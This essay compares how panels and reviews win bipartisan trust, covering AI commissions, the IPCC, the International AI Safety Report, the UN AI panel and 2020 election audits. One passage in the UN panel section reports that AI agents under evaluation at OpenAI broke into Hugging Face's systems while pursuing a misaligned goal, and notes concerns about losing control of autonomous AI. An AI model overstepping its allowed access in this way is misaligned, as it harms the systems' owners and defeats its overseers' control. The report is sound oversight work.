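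A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would do more than the other proposals to establish technical facts. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, require developers of advanced AI to take part and supply code and model weights on request, and ask the department to recommend permanent rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Although the bill is bipartisan, the programme would answer to the energy secretary, who commissioned the 2025 climate report. A board like the one that governed the Office of Technology Assessment could make the programme's findings harder to dismiss as the work of one administration.

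In a joint New York Times article in May, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, called for tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models (summarised in AI Law Wiki, 2026). They did not propose a panel, but their agreement is useful because each has some standing with his own side. However, they agreed on policies, and two people can support an audit while expecting it to find different things.

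| Proposal | Who appoints members | Who gets access to models | Facts or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's commission | Not specified | Not specified for the commission; Baird separately wants independent reviewers inside companies | Mainly policy |
| Joint select committee | Usually party leaders in each chamber | Depends on the powers Congress gives it | Mainly policy |
| House caucus | Nobody; legislators choose to join | Nobody, unless companies volunteer | Policy |
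| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No panel; the Energy Department runs the programme | The Energy Department | Tests first, then advice on policy |
| Ball and Buchanan's article | No panel | Safety auditors | Policy, though the audits would examine facts |

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for some of these plans by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Before the elections, Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. As of early December, none of the proposed commissions or committees had started work. If Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, they will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support.

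A commission with equal numbers from each party may not have balanced views on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two rival alliances. One joins progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to restrain technology companies and slow AI development. The other joins members of both parties who want to speed up AI adoption. A commission with six members from each party could draw all its members from one alliance, and the people it left out would have good reason to reject its findings. Appointments should therefore balance views on AI as well as party, much as the Office of Technology Assessment put missile contractors and Parnas on the same panel.

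## Reports that governments approve or back: the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

Politicians can disown a report even when they appointed the panel that wrote it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to make this harder by having governments approve the wording of its main conclusions. Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and nearly every government has belonged to it.

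### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report, and they and observer organisations nominate experts to write it. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors from these nominees and tries to balance them by region and expertise.

Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments. Review editors check that the authors have considered each comment, and the IPCC later publishes them all with the authors' answers. A critic can look up an objection and see why the authors rejected it.

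IPCC reports describe uncertainty in fixed terms. They give a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. For findings whose probability can be estimated, they use a separate scale on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. This avoids some of the trouble that the Office of Technology Assessment had with "significant probability", but readers don't always absorb the definitions. In a study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even with the definitions available. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

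Finally, government delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a sentence until someone rewrites it. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line.

Consensus among so many governments is hard to reach. If each of 195 governments independently had only a 1% chance of blocking a particular finding, the chance that at least one would block it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵, or 86%. In practice, governments act in groups and usually settle for a weaker sentence, so few important findings disappear altogether. Even so, because any government could have objected, including oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, a warning that survives should impress a reader who thinks governments want to play down climate change.

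Approval by 195 governments is less reassuring to a reader who thinks governments exaggerate climate change to justify taxes and regulation, because that reader will see the governments as interested parties agreeing with one another.

### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on ways of limiting climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had removed almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples. He suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Many of the delegates were also negotiating a new climate treaty and did not want to approve a sentence that another country might quote against them.

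Governments also removed figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries. The cuts made the summary less informative, though not false. The full report kept the figures and Stavins's chapter, but most politicians read only the summary.

Government involvement can also give critics a reason to distrust the scientists. After governments approved a 1995 summary that found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, the scientist Benjamin Santer revised the chapter behind that finding. The IPCC said he was responding to review comments, as its rules required. In the Wall Street Journal, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the panel of corrupting peer review. His accusation would have been easier to check if the IPCC had published each change with the comment that prompted it.

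### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. This was badly wrong. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's speculation. Reviewers had queried the passage, but their comments were not properly followed up.

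Line-by-line approval covers only the summary, so it did not catch the mistake, which was in a chapter on Asia. When an Indian government paper questioned claims of rapid glacier loss in late 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made matters worse by calling the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, for an outside review. The council reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence. It recommended stronger review editors, clearer rules for sources outside scientific journals, a policy on conflicts of interest, and a shorter term for the chair. The IPCC adopted most of these recommendations over the next two years, along with a procedure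 for correcting errors. The reforms mainly addressed accuracy, and a review by academies that already accepted mainstream climate science was unlikely to win over people who rejected it.

### Does approval bind a government?

American governments have distanced themselves from reports that the United States helped approve. In 2001, for example, the Bush administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's latest conclusions. The academy agreed with the IPCC that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming, and President Bush cited the academy's report in a speech that June. He may have found the conclusion easier to accept from an American institution.

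In October 2018, the Trump administration's delegates joined the consensus approving the summary of an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The State Department immediately said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

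Approval may still have had some effect in 2018, since the American delegates could have tried to block the summary and did not. But approval committed them to very little, and a new administration has no reason to feel bound by what its predecessor's diplomats approved.

### The party gap on climate

American Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on global warming during the decades when the IPCC was becoming more certain about it. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

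In 2001, 70% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of global warming, a gap of about 17 points. By 2018 the gap had grown to 54 points, with 89% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans saying so. Over roughly the same period, the IPCC went from calling it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming to calling human influence "unequivocal". In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans considered climate change a major threat. The Democratic figure had risen by 20 points in a decade, while the Republican figure had barely moved.

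It would be unfair to blame the IPCC for the gap, which might have been wider without it. Many voters have probably never heard that governments approve its summaries, just as many did not know about the Office of Technology Assessment's evenly split board. But the polls show that an elaborate international consensus isn't enough to keep a scientific question out of party politics.

One explanation is that voters follow cues from party leaders. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for a climate treaty in late 1997, and found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved further apart. Robert Brulle and colleagues later combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010, and found that public concern followed the positions of politicians and the state of the economy much more closely than the publication of new science.

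Voters can also react to such cues from the opposing party. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of news coverage of climate change and found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common than expressions of doubt from Republicans. They argue that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democrats championing the issue. If so, an enthusiastic endorsement from one party's leaders could make an AI finding less credible to the other party.

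Another explanation is that people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In a small experiment that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, 55% of Republicans accepted a forecast of warming after reading about a free-market solution, but only 22% did after reading about government regulation. The type of solution made little difference to Democrats.

This alone cannot explain why the gap grew, because Republicans already disliked regulation in the 1990s. But the remedies became more concrete, with the Kyoto treaty in 1997 and a bill to cap emissions in 2009. The two explanations are also hard to separate, since party leaders usually discuss the science and the remedy together. The IPCC avoids recommending policies, but readers can guess which policies a finding will be used to support.

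### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, to chair it. The UK government said the report's guiding principles drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, but the process omits the IPCC's most distinctive step, government approval of the text.

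For the International AI Safety Report, each participating government instead nominates someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair tries to reach consensus with the panel but makes the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Nominees who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The report must be neutral on policy and may not make recommendations.

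*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, ends with two notes of dissent from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers feeling that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on society. Under the IPCC's rules, Ireland could have held out for milder wording in the summary. In the interim report, the wording stayed and readers could see who objected to it, which is more useful to someone judging whether the report was alarmist.

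The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out that January with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries had nominated advisers, including China and the United States, whose nominee worked at the Commerce Department. The UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) had each nominated one too.

The writers had finished the report on December 5, 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note warning that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. The team then published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025.

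The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026 and had over 100 contributors. It narrowed its subject to the risks that arise from the most capable systems, dropping some topics from the first edition, such as copyright and environmental effects. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By November, METR was reporting success on far longer tasks, though by a looser standard. Even with that difference, a yearly report is slow for a subject that changes this quickly.

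### Who backed each edition

Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for the second edition, the same ones as before except the United States. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* still included a Commerce Department lawyer, so the Trump administration had not left immediately on taking office. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The administration gave no public reason. It was leaving the IPCC and other international bodies at about the same time, so it may have objected more to this kind of international project than to anything in the text.

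Governments that backed the report were never agreeing with its findings, because both editions state that they do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. The American withdrawal therefore changed little about how the report was written. But the report's defenders can no longer tell American critics that their own government has a representative on the panel.

The choice of writers is probably better evidence that the report is fair. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, was in the writing group. Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could escape human control, were senior advisers. But Bengio's role weakens the case, because he has publicly warned for years that AI could threaten humanity and the rules give him the final say. A more sceptical co-chair with equal power over the wording would make the report harder to dismiss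 as Bengio's opinion.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" important technologies.

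The panel had not yet published anything, so the objection could not have been to its findings. This looks like a government showing the dislike of remedies that Campbell and Kay studied. The panel can only assess evidence, but the administration expected regulation to follow. Two of the members are nevertheless from the United States, and two are from China.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on July 1, less than five months after its members were appointed. The panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI is making it progressively easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, though the extent of the biological danger remains poorly understood. The report omits military uses, a large part of the subject, because the Assembly barred the panel from considering them.

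In September the panel issued a shorter brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It adds that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A critic looking for alarmism will quote that line and leave out the caveat. The panel issued a brief in November on how countries can build their AI expertise, and the next annual report is due before a UN meeting in May 2027.

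Governments argued over how independent the UN's AI panel should be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its members work primarily for large American technology companies. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, citing the member's links to a state-owned bank.

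The Assembly also left the panel's working methods vague. The UK asked the members to publish rules on how they would handle evidence and disagreements. A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel still had not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Their complaint is fair, because a reader who suspects that the four company employees softened the report's warnings, or that Bengio strengthened them, needs to know who could change the text and how.

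Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Several other people have worked on both projects, and the UN report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports should therefore count for much less than agreement between independent assessments.

### Fast reports or approved ones

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
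|---|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates | A year, with short briefs |
| Who settles the wording | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The panel's members |
| Treatment of dissent | Governments negotiate until they reach consensus | The chair decides, and nominees can have objections noted | Members agree broadly and need not endorse every point |
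| Unpublished company evidence | Seldom central to the subject | No right to demand it; companies review drafts | No right to demand it; some members work for companies |

The AI reports can be published much faster because they don't need government approval. Going without it probably loses them little credibility in the United States, where government approval of the IPCC's reports prevented neither the party gap on climate nor the government's departure from the IPCC. Approval could matter more in countries whose governments would otherwise claim they had been ignored.

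Publishing review comments would be an easier IPCC practice to copy. The International AI Safety Report already names the organisations that review its drafts, but its rules do not require it to publish their comments. An American version could let leaders of each party nominate reviewers, then print their comments beside the authors' replies. A Republican reader could see whether the authors had answered a Republican nominee's strongest objection, and the report would not have to wait for the two parties to agree on its wording.

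Access to companies' unpublished evidence is a harder problem, because both AI projects mainly summarise existing research. The interim International AI Safety Report excluded companies from its preparation to avoid conflicts of interest. Later editions invited them to review drafts. The 2025 reviewers included the Chinese developer Zhipu but not OpenAI, and the 2026 reviewers included OpenAI but not Zhipu. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own models, but they can also stay silent about a worrying test result that nobody outside the company has seen, and adding government nominees would not reveal it.

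## Two reviews of the 2020 election: Georgia and Maricopa County

Vote counts ought to be easier to agree on than reports on climate change and AI, which depend on expert judgement that a hostile reader can always question. A count has a right answer, most American voters leave a paper record, and people from both parties can watch someone read it. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's Republican secretary of state and Arizona's Republican senators each organised a hand count of millions of ballots. Both counts put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump, and Trump accepted neither. The Georgia count was much better run, so comparing the two helps to show how far good procedure can persuade the losing side.

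### How a risk-limiting audit works

Georgia's count began as a risk-limiting audit, a check of paper ballots that has a stated maximum chance of missing a wrong election outcome. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the method. It has five steps:

1. Officials keep the paper ballots secure and maintain a chain of custody, a record of who held them at every moment. They also list how many ballots each container holds and check the total against the number of people who voted.
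2. They set the risk limit in advance. With a 5% limit, if the machines named the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the mistake.
3. They choose ballots at random in public. The Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which 20 people each roll a ten-sided die. The resulting 20-digit number goes into an open-source program that lists the ballots to pull. Anyone can enter the same number and get the same list.
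4. People read the chosen ballots by eye.
5. The auditors stop once the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all.

Older audits usually lack the last step. Many states recheck a fixed share of precincts or machines, typically 2% to 5%, no matter how close the race was, and their laws rarely specify what to do if the results don't match.

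The risk limit is the chance that an audit will miss a wrong outcome if there is one. It is easily mistaken for the chance that the confirmed winner actually lost, which is much lower than the limit if machines seldom name the wrong winner.

### Why close races need enormous samples

In the simplest version, called ballot polling, auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the winner beat a single opponent 55% to 45% in the machine count. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The score is a likelihood ratio that compares the reported result with a tie.

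With a 5% risk limit, the auditors stop when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 = 0.0050 per ballot. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, so the auditors need about 3.0/0.0050 = 600 ballots on average, almost regardless of the size of the electorate.

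For a margin of 0.3 percentage points, the multipliers are only 1.003 and 0.997, and the average rise is 0.0000045 per ballot. The auditors then need about 3.0/0.0000045, or 670,000 ballots. In general the average is about 6/*m*², where *m* is the margin as a proportion of the vote:

| Margin | Average number of ballots at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |
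| 0.3 points | 670,000 |

Colorado can use much smaller samples because it can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Georgia's ballots had no identifiers, so its auditors could not do this.

### Georgia counts every ballot

Georgia's rules set a 10% risk limit and let the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, choose which contest to audit. He chose the presidential race, which Biden led by about 0.3 points. VotingWorks, a non-profit organisation that supplied the audit software, estimated that the sample would need about 1.5 million ballots. The formula gives an average of about 510,000 for that margin and risk limit. Part of the gap is because the unrounded margin was nearer 0.25 points, and officials probably also wanted a first sample large enough to make a second unlikely.

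Finding 1.5 million specific ballots in the nine days before the certification deadline would have been nearly impossible. Raffensperger therefore ordered a hand count of every ballot, which the Carter Center calls a risk-limiting audit with a risk limit of zero. The Center thought a full count would also be easier to explain, because few people in Georgia had heard how the sampling worked and many would have distrusted it.

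Between November 13 and 18, two-person teams in all 159 Georgia counties sorted and counted 41,881 batches of ballots. Panels of one Republican and one Democrat dealt with unclear ballots. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) gives totals of 2,475,141 for Biden and 2,462,857 for Trump, a lead of 12,284. This lead differed from the one in the machine count by about 500 votes out of five million.

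The count also revealed that three counties had failed to upload memory cards holding about 3,000 votes and that Floyd County had missed about 2,600 ballots after a scanner jammed. The state acknowledged the forgotten cards in its announcement, reprinted in Now Georgia's *Georgia’s recount confirms Biden’s win*. Correcting these mistakes cut Biden's lead by about 1,400 votes, so anyone trying to protect that lead would have had a reason to hide them.

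### Watching the count and doing it

The Carter Center, which former president Jimmy Carter founded, had observed more than 110 elections abroad but never one in the United States. It sent 52 monitors to 25 counties that had more than 60% of the votes. The monitors concluded that the audit had confirmed the result, but reported some careless work. One county left an open box of ballots under a table during lunch. In another, three teams found a batch 20 ballots short before officials discovered the missing ballots stuck in a scanner's ballot box. Elsewhere, an official accepted a shortage of 20 ballots and told the team to move on.

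Both parties had observers in about 90% of the counties that the centre monitored. Some Republican observers were hostile, and police escorted Republicans out of the building in four counties. But the centre's monitors heard only one Republican observer allege that a team had put a Trump ballot in Biden's pile, and a supervisor found no error. Several Republicans instead doubted whether the ballots were legitimate. A hand count could not reassure them because it does not check signatures or voter eligibility.

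Relations were better where the parties shared the work. Three of the counties asked local parties to provide members of the counting teams, and the centre's monitors reported only one uncooperative observer in those counties. The two-party panels on unclear ballots were also mostly friendly. Three counties are too few to prove much, and their local parties may already have got on well. Still, this fits the FBI's hair review, in which the agency accepted embarrassing findings it had helped to produce.

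A Republican might discount the Carter Center's verdict because its founder was a Democrat. Raffensperger and Governor Brian Kemp's acceptance of the result was harder to dismiss, because both were Republicans who had wanted Trump to win. Trump requested a machine recount, which put Biden 11,779 votes ahead. In January 2021 he asked Raffensperger to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin.

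Both officials beat challengers backed by Trump in the 2022 Republican primaries. Georgia lets anyone vote in either party's primary, and some Democrats voted for Raffensperger, so his victory is an imperfect measure of Republican opinion. But it suggests that defending the count did not make him unacceptable to most of the party.

### The inventor's objection

The audit's most serious critic is Stark, who invented the method. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (2024), he writes that there is no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong, but also none that it was right. He argues that an audit can check a well-run election but cannot make up for a poor record of the votes.

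Part of his objection is to the voting machines. Most people who vote in person in Georgia choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a ballot for them to check. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a perfect hand count will count the wrong vote. The Carter Center cites a University of Michigan study in which only 40% of voters looked at their printed ballots and 6% caught deliberate errors. In a Georgia survey, 90% of voters said they had checked, but people may not like to admit that they didn't.

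Switching about 6,140 ballots from Trump to Biden would have produced Biden's entire lead in the hand count. If 6% of the affected voters had noticed, only about 370 people would have seen the error, and Georgia had no procedure for logging such complaints. Still, several hundred people who saw the wrong presidential candidate on their ballots would probably have attracted attention in November 2020.

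Stark also found errors in the records of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. Counting teams filled in 1,927 batch sheets, but the state's audit spreadsheet has only 1,916 rows for the county. He identified 11 missing sheets with 1,582 votes for Trump and 2,288 for Biden. Leaving them out reduced Biden's lead in the audit by 706 votes, which is a bad mistake in an audit meant to settle a close race.

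The machine recount had the opposite problem, because workers scanned some ballots more than once. Voters suing the state over its touchscreens listed 2,871 ballots that they said the recount had included two or three times. Stark checked 100 of the handwritten ones and agreed that 98 had been counted more than once. The 2,871 ballots accounted for 6,118 scans, or 3,247 too many. Even if every surplus vote had gone to Biden, removing them would have left him about 8,500 votes ahead. But the list was a sample of a longer one, and Stark says nobody can determine the full extent of the problem from the surviving records.

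Some of the discrepancies Stark found were probably less serious than they look. In one Fulton precinct, the hand count found 243 votes for Trump cast on election day, compared with 193 in the original machine count and 162 in the recount. But when early and postal votes are included, the two machine counts gave Trump almost identical totals of 2,276 and 2,273, so workers may have put some ballots in the wrong category. Stark doubts this explains everything, because the errors affected one candidate much more than the other.

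Stark is right that Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger overclaimed when he said the audit proved no votes were flipped. Raffensperger's office attributes the differences between the counts to human error and cites a study in which hand counts were up to 2% wrong. That study was done in a laboratory with different ballots, so it can't show what happened in Fulton County. But Stark also goes too far when he says there is no evidence for the outcome. Teams in 159 counties read the paper ballots while both parties observed, and they got nearly the same margin as the machines. This is good evidence against a large counting error, but much weaker evidence that the touchscreens printed voters' choices correctly.

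Raffensperger answered some of these critics by portraying them as conspiracy theorists. This was unfair, since "the evidence is incomplete" is a different claim from "Trump won". It was also bad for credibility, because if he had admitted the weaknesses himself, it would have been harder to claim later that he had covered them up.

### From batch sheets to an FBI search

Georgia published its batch sheets, so outsiders could find its mistakes. In November 2021, Kemp sent the State Election Board a review of errors that a citizen, Joe Rossi, had reported. Kemp called Fulton's audit data "sloppy" and "inconsistent", although he had certified Biden's victory. Capitol Beat's *Unsealed FBI search warrant reveals a search for fraud* (2026) reports that state investigations never found intentional fraud but criticised the county for counting errors and poor management of ballots.

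On January 28, 2026, FBI agents searched Fulton County's election centre and took 656 boxes of ballots and other records. According to the Associated Press' *FBI searched Fulton County offices in probe of possible 2020 election 'defects'* (2026), an affidavit unsealed in February gave the first public justification for the search. The Fulton County Board of Elections' *Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) quotes the affidavit's claims that the county lacked images of many ballots, scanned some ballots more than once, and reported hand-count batch totals that did not match the ballots.

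Some of these claims were accurate but did not show that anyone had cheated. Lawfare explains that a scanner counts the paper ballot and that the digital image is an optional copy, so a missing image does not mean that a vote went uncounted. An NPR review carried by Michigan Public (2026) found that state investigators had partially substantiated only one of the affidavit's five claims, the one about double scanning. A 2024 state report concluded that the double scanning did not affect the accuracy of the result. Stark's work shows that the claim about batch totals also had some basis.

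*FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election* (Groves, 2026) reports that the investigation began with a referral from Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who had tried to help Trump overturn the election. A federal judge called parts of the affidavit "troubling" but refused to order the return of the ballots. By July the FBI had assigned 260 analysts, each with about 708 records to check.

No charges had followed by November 24. That day a county judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, ordered Fulton to give the State Election Board unredacted copies of the records. *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026) reports that the board's Republican majority had wanted the records for years, although the board's chair, John Fervier, called the effort a "waste of time, money and resources". The county objected that the records could reveal how individuals had voted,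 and appealed. The next day Ellerbe put her order on hold during the appeal, according to *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (ABC News, 2026). There had been no further ruling by early December.

The search has also made the question harder to settle. The county no longer holds the original ballots, only what the federal government says is a digital copy. If the FBI says it found something in the boxes, Democrats can suspect tampering, just as Republicans have suspected the county.

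### Maricopa County lets one side run the review

Maricopa County includes Phoenix and more than half of Arizona's voters. Biden won it by 45,109 votes and the state by 10,457. Members of both main parties checked a sample of the county's ballots by hand and found no discrepancies. The county's governing board, four Republicans and one Democrat, then hired two federally accredited laboratories to examine the voting machines, and neither found evidence of tampering.

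Republicans in the state senate wanted their own review. The senate's president, Karen Fann, said it was meant to answer voters' questions and find ways to improve election law, not to overturn the result. The aim was legitimate, since many Republican voters distrusted the election and a legislature is entitled to investigate. In February 2021 a judge upheld the senate's subpoenas for nearly 2.1 million ballots and the county's machines.

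Fann hired Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida cybersecurity company that had never audited an election. Its chief executive, Doug Logan, had promoted claims that Trump lost the presidency because of fraud. The senate paid $150,000, while groups led by Trump's allies contributed about $5.7 million, so almost all the money came from people who wanted a particular answer. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, took half its money from each side of the pollution dispute and kept both out of its decisions.

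The count began in April 2021 in a Phoenix arena, without many of the protections of an ordinary audit:

- **Rules.** The company fought in court to keep its procedures secret, and observers reported that they changed after counting had started. Workers also examined ballots under ultraviolet light and photographed the paper, partly to test a rumour that someone had flown in fake ballots from Asia.
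- **Counters.** One of the people handling ballots was Anthony Kern, a former Republican legislator who had himself been a candidate in the election. The organisers removed him after a reporter photographed him at work.
- **Observers.** The state's Democratic Party sued to stop the review. Experts sent by Katie Hobbs, the Democratic secretary of state, got in only after a legal settlement.
- **Pens.** On the first day a reporter saw counters with blue pens. Auditors normally ban blue and black ink near ballots because a scanner could read a stray mark as a vote.
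- **Custody.** A subcontractor took copies of election data to a laboratory in Montana. Hobbs warned that nobody could be sure what had happened to the voting machines, and the county replaced them at a cost of about $2.8 million.

Hobbs was a Democrat who later ran for governor, so Republicans had some reason to discount her complaints. But much of the criticism came from their own party. Trey Grayson, a former Republican secretary of state of Kentucky, and Barry Burden, a political scientist, concluded in June 2021 that the review did not meet the basic standards for an election audit. Paul Boyer, a Republican senator who had at first supported the review, said, "It makes us look like idiots." The Republicans on the county's board called for it to end.

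### Why 360 votes settled nothing

Cyber Ninjas reported its results in September 2021. It counted 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official count, which widened Biden's lead by 360. The procedures were too loose to justify correcting the official total, but the finding was still strong evidence about who won. Like Richard Muller's finding on global warming, it was strong because readers had expected a different result from the team that produced it.

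Trump said the review had uncovered fraud, which he could do because most of the report was about other matters. It questioned, for example, 23,344 postal votes from people who appeared to have moved house before the election. The company had matched voters against a commercial address database, a method that can mistake one person for another with the same name and year of birth. Some people who move temporarily, such as students and members of the armed forces, can also vote legally from their old address. In January 2022 the county answered the report in detail and said it had found fewer than 100 questionable ballots out of 2.1 million.

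The senators had never said which result would end their inquiry. A risk-limiting audit needs a stopping rule for the same reason that Cogitate's theorists needed to state what would count against their theories. If the senators had agreed beforehand that a matching hand count would settle who received more votes, they could still have investigated voters' addresses as a separate question with its own test.

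Fann sent the report to the state's Republican attorney general, Mark Brnovich. In August 2022 he told her that his investigators had checked an allegation that 282 votes were cast in the names of dead people and had found only one. His office spent more than 10,000 hours on claims about the election, but the summaries showing how little it had found stayed private until his Democratic successor published them in 2023. The summaries would probably have been more persuasive if Brnovich had published them himself.

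Outsiders also had trouble checking the review. Cyber Ninjas refused to hand over its records, and in January 2022 a judge began fining it $50,000 a day. The company said it was closing. Readers of the Arizona report had to take much of it on trust. In Georgia, published batch sheets had let Stark find specific mistakes in the count, though he had no evidence that its outcome was wrong.

Stephen Richer, a Republican who took over as the county's recorder in January 2021, defended the official result throughout and lost his party's primary in 2024. He had other disputes with local Republicans, but officials elsewhere could easily conclude from his loss that accepting a count their party dislikes would hurt their careers. He still defends the result, and Groves reports that Richer described the FBI's Fulton analysts as "chasing political boogeymen".

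### A wrong total in Antrim County

Antrim County in northern Michigan is strongly Republican, so people noticed when its first results in 2020 put Biden about 3,000 votes ahead. The county clerk, herself a Republican, had changed some ballot designs late without updating every machine, so the software assigned votes to the wrong candidates. Officials soon corrected the results, which showed Trump winning by 3,788 votes.

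A local voter sued, and a judge let his experts copy data from the machines. In December 2020, the Allied Security Operations Group, a Texas company working for his side, released a report claiming that the voting system was designed to create fraud and had a 68% error rate. Trump promoted the report. Three days after its release, officials counted the county's presidential ballots by hand and found a net change of 12 votes in Trump's favour.

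The state then asked J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, to examine the data. Halderman has spent much of his career showing how to hack voting machines, so nobody could easily accuse him of being complacent about them. He confirmed that human error had caused the wrong totals and that the software should have done more to prevent it. He also found that the 68% was a proportion of lines in a machine's log, not of votes, and that many of those lines recorded harmless events.

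The Michigan senate's oversight committee, which had three Republicans and one Democrat, also investigated. Its chair, Ed McBroom, was a Republican who had voted for Trump. In June 2021 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of widespread or systematic fraud. It rejected the theories about Antrim and asked the attorney general to consider investigating people who had used false claims about the county to raise money. Trump responded by attacking McBroom and publishing his office phone number.

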